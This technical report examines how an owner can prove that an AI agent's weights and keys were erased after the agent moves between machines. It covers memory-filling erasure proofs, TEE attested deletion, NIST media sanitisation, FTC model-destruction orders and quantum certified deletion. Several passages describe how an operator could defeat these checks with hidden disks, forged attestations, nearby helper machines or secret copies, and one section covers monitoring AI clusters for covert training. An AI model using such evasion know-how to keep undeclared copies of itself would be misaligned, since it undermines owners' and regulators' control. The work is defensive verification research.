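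Overwriting all of a computer's memory is difficult because the operating system gives each program virtual addresses and decides where the data are physically stored, sometimes moving them to disk. Amodo Design therefore built its erasing program into the core of a stripped-down Linux system, where it could control physical memory. The computer crashes if the program takes too much memory, so some must remain unwiped. The company expects this to be less than 1 GiB, but it still has to reduce the space that the GPU drivers need.

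A server's working memory, GPU memory and disks must all be full at the same time, or the operator could move the model from one to another during the test. A single modern GPU can hold the whole compressed model. The operator could also cheat by using the server's GPU to quickly recalculate labels missing from working memory. To prevent this, Amodo Design uses one hash function for working memory and disks, which runs fast on the processor, and another for GPU memory, which suits the GPU.

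Most of the computing time goes into labels that the server doesn't keep. To fill 130 GiB with 32-byte labels, it has to store 4.4 billion of them, but one large graph requires 9.1 trillion, or about 2,084 for each label kept. At 40.9 million hashes a second, this takes

9.1 × 10¹² / (40.9 × 10⁶) ≈ 222,000 seconds,

or about 61 hours. Amodo Design reduced the time by dividing the memory into many smaller graphs, which the server can calculate in parallel. Each only has to be large enough that the processor can't recalculate a missing label before the time limit. The processor can perform 40,900 hashes in one millisecond, so the company chose graphs that require at least 65,536. With this method, it estimates 43 minutes for the working memory and GPU memory of a GB200 compute tray.

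The margin is fairly thin. The limit is one millisecond, and the tested processor needs 1.6 milliseconds for 65,536 hashes, so someone with hardware 1.6 times as fast could recalculate a missing label in time. The company considers the limit generous, and a shorter one would widen the margin. It also corrected its first published times, which did not account for part of the rule that the server may store only labels that are hard to recalculate.

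Disks are much slower. Amodo Design's 1 TB disk was advertised as writing 4,000 MB a second, but it slowed sharply after about 12 GiB and averaged 160 MiB a second. Filling it took about an hour and 35 minutes, and filling the 15 TB in a GB200 system could take more than 24 hours. If A's 2,000 GB were all on one disk of this kind, filling it would take more than three hours, however fast the network. Disks also contain spare blocks that only their own controllers can reach, so some old data may survive even after A has filled every block it can address.

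Without the disks, sending the data may be better for a single server. At 400 gigabits a second, 2,000 GB arrives in 40 seconds, while calculating labels on a GB200 tray takes an estimated 43 minutes. Amodo Design chose to calculate the labels because a whole rack has about 500 TB to fill, which would take two to three hours over one such link.

### Machines in the next rack

The time limit works only if every possible helper is farther away than A, which is rarely true in a data centre. Light travels about 200 km through optical fibre in one millisecond, so under Amodo Design's limit a machine almost 100 km away could supply the answer. The verifier also has to be close to A, ideally on a direct cable, so it can't be in the owner's office in another city.

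A much shorter time limit would exclude distant machines but not necessarily nearby ones. A needs about 100 nanoseconds to read a block from its working memory, and a signal can travel to a machine ten metres away and back in the same time. Network switches between the two machines add microseconds, which the verifier might detect if there were no switches between itself and A. The method fails for disks because reading a block from a flash disk takes tens of microseconds, and A could get the same block from a neighbour's working memory just as quickly.

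Isolation is therefore necessary. If the owner has a trusted technician on site, the simplest method is for them to unplug every cable except power and the one to the verifier. The alternative is to treat all the connected machines as one prover and wipe them together. Splitting the model across a thousand servers doesn't help the operator much, because about 395 random checks per server still reduce the chance of escape to one in a thousand. Memory that the verifier can't wipe is a bigger problem. If each server keeps 1 GiB for its operating system and drivers, 33 servers together have enough space for the 35 GB model. Network switches also have memory, and Amodo Design has not yet worked out how to wipe it.

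### Memory wipes under AI agreements

Governments may one day want such proofs from each other. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, by Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes a way for rival states to check compliance with an AI agreement. Devices on the network cables would record hashes of all traffic, and inspectors could later demand that the operator reproduce a random sample of the computation behind it.

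Memory wiping is one of the supporting measures against secret training runs, whose results have to be stored somewhere between sessions. If the operator has to wipe the machines and reload only declared data, those results are lost unless they have already left the cluster. To guard against that, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose taps on every cable between the cluster and the outside world. Their gateway should also block signals hidden in the timing of messages. The system is still a design, and they estimate that a small team of engineers would need a few months to build a demonstration device.

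Cankaya thinks governments will accept such a system only if it costs less than 10 percent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 percent. A daily 43-minute wipe would take up 3 percent of a server's working time. If the disks were included, a daily wipe would leave no time for anything else. Amodo Design is therefore considering partial wipes, as well as data centres that keep storage separate from the machines to be wiped.

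However, an agreement may not need a one-in-a-thousand guarantee. Cankaya assumes that a state wants its cheating to stay secret, so a substantial risk of discovery may be enough to deter it. Forty rounds would detect a hidden 35 GB model on A about half the time. But a fault can also cause a wrong or late answer, so a cheating state could blame a fault. Cankaya wants the parties to agree in advance on how to investigate any wrong or late answer.

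An erasure proof also can't show how much memory a machine has. If the operator adds an undeclared disk, A can fill its 2,000 GB, answer every question correctly and still have the model. Finding such a disk takes physical inspection. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests cameras, searches for undeclared clusters, and checks of building designs for hidden rooms, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds counting the chips and comparing a data centre's power use with what the declared chips should need. The power comparison may reveal a hidden cluster of GPUs, each of which uses hundreds of watts, but it won't reveal one extra disk that uses a few watts, or none if it is unplugged.

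### An enclave that attests to its own deletion

If A has a TEE, the agent's program can delete its own secrets and report that it has done so. The verifier sends a nonce. The program then stops the agent, overwrites the payment key and the data key in protected memory, and requests an attestation report that includes a hash of the nonce and a message confirming the deletion. Anyone who reads the program's code can check that it sends this message only after overwriting the keys.

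| | Filling the memory | Attested deletion |
|---|---|---|
| What the verifier has to trust | The declared memory size and the isolation of the machine | The chip, its maker and the program |
| Time needed | Minutes to hours | Usually under a second for keys |
| Can cover a 32-byte key | No | Yes |
| Effect of a forged attestation report | None | The proof is worthless |
| Detects an earlier copy elsewhere | No | No |

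Attested deletion is much more convenient, and for keys it is the only one of the two that works. But the attestation covers only what the program controls. A clone can keep using the key after the first instance has correctly reported deleting its own copy. A new instance can also open the sealed file later, unless the program first deletes the hardware counter that the file depends on, as the migration library by Alder and colleagues does. The weights may also be in GPU memory or on an ordinary disk, where the operator can read them without the program detecting it.

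A's operator could use a key extracted by a method such as TEE.fail to sign a deletion report for a program that never ran. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* considers the difficulty of auditing the hardware the biggest problem with such uses of TEEs. Cankaya's design avoids relying on TEEs because rival governments are unlikely to trust each other's chip suppliers. Filling the memory is not vulnerable to key extraction because there is no secret key on A to extract.

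SPEED, a 2018 design for small devices, uses trusted software instead of a special chip. A protected piece of code on the device erases the memory and checks that the verifier is nearby. Gil-Pons and colleagues point out that this code must supervise the device's memory at all times, which may slow down every other program. SPEED also has no formal security proof.

An owner who trusts A's chip can use attested deletion for the keys, and may not need to overwrite the weights if only encrypted ones are left on the disk. If the owner doesn't trust the chip, the best available procedure is to replace the payment key, disconnect A from other machines, inspect it for extra storage and fill its memory while a nearby verifier supervises.

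Even this procedure proves only that A didn't have the model during the test. If the operator copied the 35 GB to another machine the day before, A can erase its own copy, pass any number of rounds, and have the model again 28 seconds after the operator reconnects the network cable.

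## Destroying keys and media, and certifying it

An owner can deal with such a copy without finding it, as long as it is encrypted. Reading the copy requires the 32-byte data key, so if the owner destroys every copy of that key, all the encrypted copies become unreadable at once. This is *cryptographic erasure*. *CE*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines it as sanitising one or more of the keys that protect the data, so that recovering the data is infeasible. Shredding a disk, by contrast, destroys only the copies on that disk.

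The encrypted file survives, and an attacker can keep it for decades, so the encryption has to be strong. NIST expects a strength of at least 128 bits, according to *NIST 800 88 R2 Media Sanitization Guidelines*, a summary by BitRaser, which sells erasure software. Trying every 128-bit key at a trillion keys a second would take about 10¹⁹ years.

### When destroying the key destroys the weights

Cryptographic erasure works only if the owner encrypted the weights before first writing them to the disk. Chandramouli and Hibbard (2025), in the July draft of *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, advise against it if someone switched on encryption after storing sensitive data, or if nobody knows whether that happened. If the owner copied the unencrypted 140 GB to A and encrypted it the next day, parts of the unencrypted version may still be on the disk, and destroying the key does not remove them.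 The developer who trained the model probably also has unencrypted weights on other machines.

The owner also has to destroy every copy of the key, including backups and *escrowed* keys, which a third party keeps in case the owner loses theirs. With envelope encryption, the owner can destroy the wrapping key and leave the wrapped data key where it is. This works only if nobody has kept an unwrapped copy of the data key, and A could have kept one, since it unwrapped the key to load the model.

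Finally, no readable copy of the weights must remain anywhere. While the agent runs, its GPU holds the decrypted weights. Switching A off clears the GPU's memory and A's working memory, but the operating system may have moved some of the working memory to disk or saved it there after a crash. Software that runs models may also store a converted version of the weights, such as the 35 GB one, to start faster next time. The agent's conversations can survive in a log file even if the weights are gone.

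### One missed backup

In the A-to-B example, a single forgotten tape is enough to undo the erasure:

1. In March, the owner stores the encrypted weights on A, together with their wrapped data key.
2. In April, an administrator backs up the key service to a tape, including the wrapping key.
3. In June, the agent moves to B, where the weights are under new keys. A erases its unwrapped data key, and the owner deletes the old wrapping key from the key service.
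4. In July, someone restores the tape on another machine, unwraps the old data key and decrypts the file that is still on A's disk.

Both deletions in June happened, but an accurate record of them would not include the tape. The weights can be recovered as long as one copy of the encrypted file and one copy of a key that opens it exist anywhere. The tape would have done no harm if it had contained only the encrypted file. The bank still rejects A's old payment key, so single authority survives, but the claim that no other copy exists is false.

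Chandramouli and Hibbard recommend against relying on cryptographic erasure for a device whose keys have been backed up or escrowed, unless the organisation is highly confident that it knows where those keys went.

### What a hardware security module can show

The owner is less likely to overlook a backup of the wrapping key if the key stays in a *hardware security module* (HSM). An HSM is a tamper-resistant device that stores keys and uses them on request, so other machines never need copies. When an administrator deletes a key, the HSM can log the key's identifier and the time, and some HSMs sign the log.

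If the HSM works as its maker claims, this record shows that the key is gone from that device. It doesn't show whether a second HSM has the same key, and many owners keep a second one so that a single hardware failure won't make all their data unreadable.

The key's history is better evidence. PKCS #11, a common standard for communicating with HSMs, includes labels that show whether the device generated the key and whether the key has ever been exportable. If the device generated the key, never allowed its export and never backed it up, deleting it probably destroyed the only copy. The owner has to check the backup settings separately, because some HSMs can copy even a non-exportable key to another HSM of the same make. This evidence doesn't cover the data key, which left the key service when A loaded the model.

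Cloud key services usually delay deletion, since a mistake would make the customer's data permanently unreadable. AWS's service, for example, has a waiting period of 7 to 30 days. Nobody can use the key during that time, but an authorised administrator can cancel the deletion. If the owner orders the deletion on the day of the move and chooses 30 days, anyone who takes over such an administrator's account in that time can bring the key back. After that, the owner has to trust that the provider has also removed the key from its backups.

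### Clear, purge and destroy

Companies as well as US agencies commonly refer to SP 800-88, NIST's guidelines for erasing storage media. Revision 2 replaced the 2014 version in September 2025. According to NIST's announcement, *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (2025), the new version focuses on how an organisation should manage erasure and leaves most technical details to other standards, such as IEEE 2883. It keeps three methods of erasure.

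| Method | What the operator does | Whom it should stop | Can the disk be used again? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Overwrites everything the user can address, or resets the device | Someone using the disk's normal interface | Yes |
| Purge | Uses the drive's own erase commands, destroys its keys or demagnetises it | A well-equipped laboratory | Usually |
| Destroy | Melts, burns or disintegrates the disk | A well-equipped laboratory | No |

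Cryptographic erasure counts as a purge if the keys and the encryption meet the conditions. Chandramouli and Hibbard note that it typically takes a fraction of a second and may be the only option for cloud storage, where the customer can't reach the physical disks. Revision 2 widens the range of keys an owner may destroy for this purpose and clarifies when keys managed outside the device are acceptable.

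Shredding is becoming less reliable because each fragment of denser storage can contain more data. A fragment with only 32 readable bytes could still contain a payment key. BitRaser reports that the guidelines now limit shredding and pulverising to the least sensitive data.

### Why overwriting misses part of a flash drive

Flash memory cells wear out after a limited number of writes, so the drive's controller spreads writes across them. When a program overwrites a block, the controller puts the new data in different cells and updates its internal map. The old data stay in the original cells, which the program cannot address, until the controller erases them.

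Drives also contain more memory than they make available. Chandramouli and Hibbard give the example of a drive with 1,024 GB of physical storage, of which the user can address 900 GB. Even if A's operator fills all 900 GB with random data, up to 124 GB of older data may remain, enough for three copies of the 35 GB model. Someone would have to bypass the controller to read it, for instance by removing the memory chips.

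Overwriting more times doesn't solve this. Operators used to overwrite magnetic disks as many as 39 times, a practice the draft advises against. Demagnetising a flash drive doesn't work either, because flash doesn't store data magnetically.

A drive's built-in erase command can reach the spare cells, but the owner has to trust that the manufacturer implemented it properly. The draft includes a sample statement for a fictional self-encrypting drive. If this drive finds a defect where a key is stored, it tries to rewrite that location and reports success if the rest of the operation worked. Its owner might receive a success message while a trace of the key remained in a damaged cell.

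### What the certificate records

After erasing a device, the organisation should complete a certificate that records the manufacturer, model and serial number, the type of storage, the method and technique, the tool and its version, and how somebody verified the result. The certificate also includes the name, position and signature of the person responsible, and the date and place.

Verification usually means checking that the tool finished without errors. According to BitRaser, Revision 2 doesn't require anyone to sample the disk's contents afterwards unless the organisation's own rules do.

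The certificate identifies a disk and has no field for a model or its hash. Listing where backups are stored is optional in the draft. Chandramouli and Hibbard point out that if an organisation loses track of its devices earlier on, its certificates show that it erased particular devices but not whether it erased all of them. A certificate for one of A's disks is therefore of limited use to an owner who doesn't know how many disks A had. The certificate is also only a signed statement, so the owner can't rely on it if the operator is dishonest.

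### Models that regulators ordered destroyed

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has ordered companies to destroy algorithms since 2019. Digiday reports that the agency's 2019 order against Cambridge Analytica, a political data firm, covered any algorithms derived even partly from data the firm collected through a Facebook app.

In the 2021 case against Everalbum, for example, the FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave the company, which ran a photo app called Ever, 90 days to destroy all models and algorithms it had developed "in whole or in part" using biometric data from the app's users. This included models for which these users' data made up only a small share of the training data. Everalbum then had to confirm the destruction in a written statement under penalty of perjury.

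The order did not require an independent expert to inspect the company's servers. The FTC could demand further sworn reports and records, due within ten days, interview employees who agreed, and have its staff pose as customers. Everalbum had to keep records showing its compliance, and the order was to last at least 20 years. Akin Gump's *FTC Requires Company to Delete Proprietary Algorithm* notes that the company owed no money but could face civil penalties for each violation of the order. Anyone who knowingly signed a false statement would also risk prosecution for perjury, which carries up to five years in prison.

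In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo accepted similar terms over a weight-management app for children as young as eight. They too had 90 days to destroy the models and submit a sworn statement, according to *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information* (2022). The Justice Department's *Weight Management Companies Kurbo Inc. and WW International Inc. Agree* reports that they also paid a $1.5 million penalty for unlawfully collecting children's data. The FTC later sought the same remedy against Amazon's Ring, which makes security cameras, and an education technology company, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Algorithm disgorgement*.

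The FTC may now be less willing to order deletion. In March 2026 it settled with the dating site OkCupid and Match Group over a transfer of users' photos to Clarifai, a facial-recognition company. The settlement required no payment or deletion, according to Law360's *US FTC could be headed away from data deletion remedies*. Clarifai, which the FTC did not accuse of wrongdoing, still deleted about three million photos and the models it had trained on them, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos*.

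The evidence for this is thin. PetaPixel's *AI Facial Recognition Firm Deletes Millions of OkCupid User Photos* (2026) reports that Clarifai certified to the FTC on 7 April that it had deleted the photos. Nine days later, Clarifai made its statement about the models to the office of Lori Trahan, a member of Congress. It also told her office that it had not shared the photos with anyone else. Clarifai received the photos in 2014, so that assurance has to cover 12 years.

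Other enforcers and private litigants have also begun to ask for models to be destroyed. The legal article *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* criticises extending this remedy from models built on unlawfully collected data to models whose use causes harm, and concludes that the remedy is often inappropriate.

### What each kind of evidence would reveal about a lie

Suppose A's operator agrees to destroy the model but first copies the 35 GB version to a disk that isn't on any inventory. The owner could ask for four kinds of evidence.

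| Evidence | What it can establish | What could expose a lie | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sworn statement | A named person accepts legal liability for the claim | An employee, a leaked message or the model turning up in use | Any copy that nobody reports |
| Witnessed destruction | Particular disks no longer exist | Serial numbers that don't match the inventory | Undeclared disks and earlier copies |
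| Audit log | Which copies and deletions the system recorded | A recorded copy with no matching deletion, or a gap in the log | Copying that bypasses the logging software |
| Signed deletion record from an HSM | A particular device deleted a particular key | An invalid signature, or a record that the key was exportable | Other copies of the key and any plain weights |

The witness would truthfully report that A's declared disks were shredded, and the HSM would have deleted its key. The log would also be accurate, though incomplete, if the operator made the copy on a machine without logging. Only the sworn statement would be false, because only it covers every copy. It is also the easiest to fake, since the operator just has to sign it.

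An owner should therefore ask for a sworn statement that lists every copy ever made, and use the other evidence to check it. A log is more useful if it begins before the weights reach A and someone other than A's operator keeps it. The witness should bring an inventory made at purchase and check the serial numbers against it. These checks still wouldn't find the hidden disk, but the operator would have to lie about more details, which an employee who knew about the disk could contradict.

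A retained model can be worth far more than the fine for keeping it. The threat of a perjury charge deters the person who signs more than it deters the company, so the owner should want a signature from someone senior enough to find out what happened to the weights. The threat is of little use against an operator in a country where the owner has no way to enforce it.

### When the owner has to keep a copy

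Sometimes the law forbids destruction. A company involved in a lawsuit may have to keep a model as evidence, under a *legal hold*. The Everalbum order let the company keep material that a court, a government agency or another legal duty required it to keep, but its sworn statement had to describe the material and give the reason for keeping it. Once the duty ended, the company had 30 days to destroy the material and swear that it had done so. The Federal Records Act similarly limits which records US government agencies may destroy.

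Developers may also choose to preserve models, as Anthropic committed to do in 2025. A developer that makes this promise can't claim that no other copy exists, but the promise doesn't threaten single authority.

A company under a legal hold can limit the risk by keeping only an encrypted file and splitting its key among, say, the company, the opposing party and a neutral custodian, so that all three shares are needed to open it. When the hold ends, any one of them can make the file unreadable by destroying their share, as long as nobody has kept a copy of that share or of the whole key. The company then doesn't have to trust the opposing party to delete anything, but accidentally losing one share during the hold would make the evidence unreadable while it is still needed.

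## Quantum methods for keys and data that cannot be copied

A custodian can destroy a share of a key in front of witnesses and still have a copy at home. Inspecting the original wouldn't reveal this, because a program copies ordinary data by reading each bit and writing the same value elsewhere, which leaves the original unchanged. *Quantum encryption with certified deletion* (Broadbent and Islam, 2019) compares an encrypted file with a locked safe. Someone who returns the safe without ever having had its key has given up the contents, but someone who returns the file may have kept a copy that they can decrypt if they later get the key.

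Data stored in quantum states are different. Reading such a state usually changes it, and nobody can copy a state they don't know.

### Why an unknown quantum state can't be copied

A *qubit* is the quantum counterpart of a bit. It can be in the state |0⟩, the state |1⟩, or a *superposition* a|0⟩ + b|1⟩, where a² + b² = 1 (a and b can also be complex, but the argument is the same). Measuring it gives 0 with probability a² and 1 with probability b². The measurement also puts the qubit into the state that matches the result, so measuring it again reveals nothing more about a and b.

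The no-cloning theorem, published in 1982, has a short proof. Suppose a machine could copy any qubit onto a blank one that starts as |0⟩. It would then have to turn |0⟩|0⟩ into |0⟩|0⟩, and |1⟩|0⟩ into |1⟩|1⟩. Quantum mechanics is linear, so what the machine does to a superposition follows from what it does to each part. If the machine receives (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2, the result must be

(|0⟩|0⟩ + |1⟩|1⟩) / √2.

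Two true copies would instead be

(|0⟩|0⟩ + |0⟩|1⟩ + |1⟩|0⟩ + |1⟩|1⟩) / 2.

These states differ, because measuring both qubits always gives equal results in the first but gives unequal results half the time in the second. So no machine can copy every qubit.

The theorem doesn't cover known states. Anyone who knows a and b can prepare as many copies as they like, and the machine in the proof copies plain zeros and ones perfectly. Writing the agent's weights into qubits as zeros and ones would therefore not prevent anyone from copying them.

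### Two ways to read one qubit

Protection comes from using two *bases*, or ways of writing and reading a bit. In the computational basis, 0 is |0⟩ and 1 is |1⟩. In the Hadamard basis, 0 is (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 and 1 is (|0⟩ − |1⟩)/√2.

If the writer and the reader use the same basis, the reader gets the right bit. If they use different bases, the reader gets 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the original bit is lost. Someone who reads a single qubit without knowing its basis can't tell whether they got the right bit.

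### Certified deletion step by step

Suppose the owner wants a spare machine, C, to hold an encrypted secret, and may later want proof that C has given it up. Broadbent and Islam's scheme works like this:

1. The owner chooses a random bit and a basis for each of several hundred or thousand qubits. Those in the computational basis are the *data qubits*, and those in the Hadamard basis are the *check qubits*.
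2. The owner hashes the data bits to a string x as long as the message and calculates c = message ⊕ x ⊕ u, where u is another random string and ⊕ adds two strings bit by bit without carrying.
3. C receives the qubits and c. The owner keeps the list of bases, the check bits, the choice of hash function and u, which together form the decryption key.
4. If C is to read the message, the owner sends it the key. C measures the data qubits in the computational basis, recalculates x and recovers the message from c.
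5. If C is to delete the message, it measures every qubit in the Hadamard basis and sends back the results as an ordinary string of bits.
6. The owner compares this string with the check bits and accepts if nearly all of them match.

An honest deletion produces the correct check bits and destroys the data bits, which were encoded in the other basis. C can't treat the two groups differently because it doesn't know which qubits are which. The full scheme also corrects errors in the data qubits.

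Suppose C cheats by first measuring every qubit in the computational basis and keeping the results. It now has all the data bits, but each check qubit has given it a random result and no longer contains the check bit. Whatever C reports for that position is right with probability 1/2, so C passes n checks with probability

(1/2)ⁿ = 2⁻ⁿ.

For 100 checks, this probability is less than one in 10³⁰. If the owner accepts up to four errors in 100 to allow for noise, it rises to about three in 10²⁴, which is still negligible.

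C could also cheat on only a few qubits. If half of 200 qubits are checks and C reads ten qubits in the computational basis, it learns about five data bits and passes with a probability between 5 and 6 percent. The hash in step 2 makes these few bits useless, because x depends on all the data bits together.

### What the proof covers

The security proof is about a game. C receives an encryption either of a message it has chosen or of a string of zeros, sends back its deletion string, and only then gets the decryption key. C wins if the owner accepts the deletion and C says that it received its own message. Broadbent and Islam show that C's chance of winning is almost the same in both cases. With s data qubits, n check qubits, m qubits in total, and a message of ℓ bits, the difference is at most

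√( 2^(ℓ − s(1 − h(δ + ν))) ) + 4 exp( −s n² ν² / (m(n + 1)) ).

Here δ is the share of wrong answers the owner tolerates, ν is a margin that can be chosen to make the total small, and h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). For a 32-byte key and δ = 2 percent, 1,050 data qubits and 1,050 check qubits bring the difference below one in a million.

So C provably can no longer recover this message from this ciphertext, even if it later obtains the key and has unlimited computing power. The proof doesn't cover other copies of the message, including the owner's.

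Certified deletion also fails if C had the decryption key before deleting anything. The key lists the bases, so C could measure the data qubits in the computational basis to get the message, and the check qubits in the Hadamard basis to get every correct check bit. Certified deletion therefore can't show that machine A has kept no copy of the weights, because A needed the key to run the agent. It suits a machine that stores data it has never been allowed to read, such as the spare C or a custodian with one share of a key.

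*Quantum Encryption with Certified Deletion, Revisited* (2021) points out that the original scheme requires the owner to send qubits and lets only someone with a secret key check the deletion. Kalai and Raizes (2026) remove both restrictions in *Semi-Quantum Cryptography with Certified Deletion*. In their scheme, the owner sends only ordinary messages, from which the server prepares the quantum ciphertext, and anyone can check the deletion. The owner can also retrieve the data and verify that the server has deleted it in one operation, which is close to an ideal move from A to B.

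Their security depends on the assumption that quantum computers cannot efficiently solve *learning with errors* (LWE), the problem of solving linear equations that contain small random errors. *Quantum Proofs of Deletion for Learning with Errors* (2022) describes related schemes in which such an assumption only has to hold until the deletion. An attacker who breaks the encryption after that cannot recover the deleted data. Size is still a problem. *Constant-Rate Certified Deletion* (2026) calls existing schemes of this kind significantly inefficient and tries to reduce their size.

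### A signing key that works once

The payment key needs a different method. If B stored an ordinary key in qubits, it would have to read the key to sign a payment and could then copy it. In 2020 Amos, Georgiou, Kiayias and Zhandry proposed *one-shot signatures*, in which the signing key is a quantum state and signing destroys it. The public key, the message and the signature are ordinary data, so the bank needs no quantum equipment.

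Shmueli and Zhandry (2025), in *On One-Shot Signatures, Quantum vs Classical Binding, and Obfuscating Permutations*, use a special hash function H, for which many inputs share each output. In outline, signing a single bit works as follows:

1. B prepares a superposition of all possible inputs, calculates H on it and measures only the output, y. This y is the public key. B is left with a superposition of all the inputs whose hash is y, and that is the signing key.
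2. To sign the bit 0 or 1, B measures the first qubit. If the result is the wrong bit, B applies an operation that swaps the inputs starting with 0 for those starting with 1.
3. B measures the remaining qubits and gets a single input x, which is the signature.
4. The bank checks that x starts with the signed bit and that H(x) = y.

Once B has measured x, the other inputs are gone. B would need a second input with the same hash to sign the opposite bit too, and H is designed to make finding one infeasible. Signing a longer message takes one such key per bit, or one larger key for the whole message.

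This means nobody can duplicate the key, since someone with two copies could sign 0 with one and 1 with the other. Even B, the machine that generated the key, can't duplicate it, because B can't choose y in advance and never has a description of the state that would let it prepare another copy.

### Passing on authority without a registry

Shmueli and Zhandry describe how people could pass on quantum money by sending only ordinary messages. The same steps would work for the agent:

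1. A generates a one-shot key, and the owner signs its public key with an ordinary signature.
2. Before the move, B generates its own one-shot key and sends A the public part.
3. A signs the message "the next key is B's". This destroys A's key.
4. B shows the bank the owner's signature and A's signature. The bank can check both without asking anyone.

A can't name machine C as well, because it has nothing left to sign with. Muraleedharan, Pham and colleagues (2026) point out in *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* that with ordinary signatures, a shared record such as a blockchain would have to enforce this limit. If the network loses A's message, A can send it again, since the signature is ordinary data and names only B.

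Each payment also uses up a key, so every payment order has to name B's next one. The bank must refuse any message that names two successors, because Muraleedharan and colleagues describe a method called *quantum fire* that creates duplicates by signing two new public keys at once. The bank also has to ignore a second copy of the same order. *A Simple and Efficient One-Shot Signature Scheme* (2025) mentions a weaker kind of security that allows several signatures on one message, so a bank that recognised orders by their signatures could pay twice. According to *Quantum Key Exchange from Public Quantum Money* (2026), the known constructions rule this out.

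This would let only one instance at a time act as the agent, but it would not stop other instances from running. The model can keep running on A, and two instances on B can compete for the same key. There is also no backup, so if B's quantum memory fails, nobody can act as the agent until the owner starts a new chain of signatures. If B was only unreachable, both chains are valid until the bank cancels the old one, so the owner still needs a record of which chain is current, though this record matters only after a failure.

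### What one-shot signatures still need

For five years nobody had a valid proof that one-shot signatures were possible. Amos and colleagues' proof contained an error that Shmueli and Zhandry call fatal, although it didn't lead to an actual attack. Shmueli and Zhandry's own proof uses a new construction and three assumptions. Two are fairly standard: LWE is hard, and some functions are easy to calculate but hard to reverse. The third is that secure *indistinguishability obfuscation* exists. This is a way of scrambling programs so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs a scrambled version came from. The scheme needs it because everyone has to be able to run programs that contain the secrets behind H.

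In Muraleedharan and colleagues' version, a trusted party also has to create those programs. It picks a secret key, builds it into the programs and publishes them in scrambled form. Anyone who learned the key might be able to forge signatures, so the owner and the bank have to trust that this party didn't keep it.

Muraleedharan and colleagues, at the companies BTQ Technologies and QPerfect, designed quantum circuits for the scheme without the obfuscation. Signing one bit would take between 206 and 2,438 *logical qubits*, each made of many physical qubits so that errors can be corrected. Generating a key at the largest size would take about 678 million operations, or 11 minutes if they ran one after another at a microsecond each. A secure version needs the obfuscation, and nobody can run one yet because current obfuscation methods would make the circuits far too large.

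The largest of these circuits has a security parameter λ of only 10, while cryptographers usually want about 128. The signing key takes 2λ² + λ qubits, or 32,896 for λ = 128. *Unclonable Cryptography in Linear Quantum Memory* (2025) describes keys whose size grows only in proportion to λ, but proves them secure only in a model where attackers can run part of the scheme without being able to examine its code.

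The simplified circuits also let an attacker get two signing keys for the same public key by running key generation twice with entangled inputs (inputs whose measurements give matching results). Obfuscation alone doesn't stop this. Muraleedharan and colleagues suggest a possible fix, but no one has proved that it works, so their version doesn't yet guarantee a single key.

### Programs that can't be copied

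A company that licenses weights would rather protect the whole model than a key. In *Quantum Copy-Protection and Quantum Money*, Aaronson (2011) asked whether a quantum state could be a program that lets its user compute a function f but not make a second program for f. He proved that this is possible for any family of functions that nobody can efficiently learn from inputs and outputs, but the proof assumes a quantum oracle, a hypothetical device that anyone can use without being able to see how it works.

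Quantum copy protection cannot work for a function that a buyer can learn from the program's outputs. Suppose a program multiplies its input by one secret number and adds another. A buyer can run it on 0 and 1, work out both numbers, and write an ordinary program that does the same. The no-cloning theorem doesn't prevent this, because the buyer never copies the quantum state.

A trained model has the same weakness, since its customers pay for its outputs and can train an imitation on them (a later section covers this). Aaronson's theorem would apply only if the model were unlearnable, meaning that its behaviour could not be reproduced efficiently. Nobody has shown this for a 70-billion-parameter model, although the possibility of imitation doesn't prove that such a model is learnable in this strict sense. A buyer may also be content with a close imitation.

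*Secure Software Leasing* (Ananth and La Placa, 2020) showed that, under cryptographic assumptions, no method can protect every unlearnable function, so being hard to learn isn't enough either. *New Approaches for Quantum Copy-Protection* (2020) explains that the counterexample is a program that nobody can learn by choosing inputs and seeing the outputs, but that anyone who has the program itself can learn. Roughly, one of its outputs is an encrypted value. Someone who has the program can run it on that value without decrypting it, and the result unlocks the program's complete description. This doesn't contradict Aaronson, because his sealed device prevents anyone from running the program in this way. Some useful programs may still be protectable.

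Ananth and La Placa also proposed a more modest aim, *secure software leasing*. The owner hands over the program as a quantum state, and the customer returns it when the lease ends. The customer should then be unable to run the program. *Quantum copy-protection of compute-and-compare programs in the quantum random oracle model* (2020) explains that this is weaker than copy protection because a pirated copy counts only if it works with the official procedure for running the program. The guarantee does not cover a customer who converts the program to another format. This is a serious gap for weights, because engineers routinely convert models between formats.

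Ananth and La Placa proved that even leasing is impossible for programs in general. The positive results cover very simple programs. *Quantum Money from Hidden Subspaces* (2012) discusses point functions, which only recognise one password, and calls this an extremely restricted task. *Secure Software Leasing Without Assumptions* (2021) covers *compute-and-compare* programs, which calculate a value and report whether it equals a secret one, but a language model is not a program of this kind.

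### Quantum memories and a 140 GB model

For certified deletion, C has to store the qubits until the owner asks C to delete them. Preparing and measuring single qubits is within reach of current technology, as Broadbent and Islam note, but storing them is harder. In *Practical quantum tokens*, Kukharchyk, Boche and colleagues (2026) call quantum memory a key unsolved challenge for quantum tokens, devices that store quantum states as proof of identity or payment.

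Kukharchyk and colleagues cite quantum storage times of up to 18 hours for rare-earth atoms in an optical memory and up to two seconds for electron spins in silicon. These are record figures for the materials, but a usable token must also let someone write and read its qubits reliably. *A digital twin of atomic ensemble quantum memories* (2025), which simulates a token protocol based on a real experiment, includes a compact memory with a lifetime of 180 microseconds. *Quantum Secure Authentication with Color Centers in Diamond* (2025) presents a design rather than a working device. The design would store each photon of a token in its own spin inside a diamond, and the paper estimates how often a bank would accept such tokens given noise, losses and attempts at cloning.

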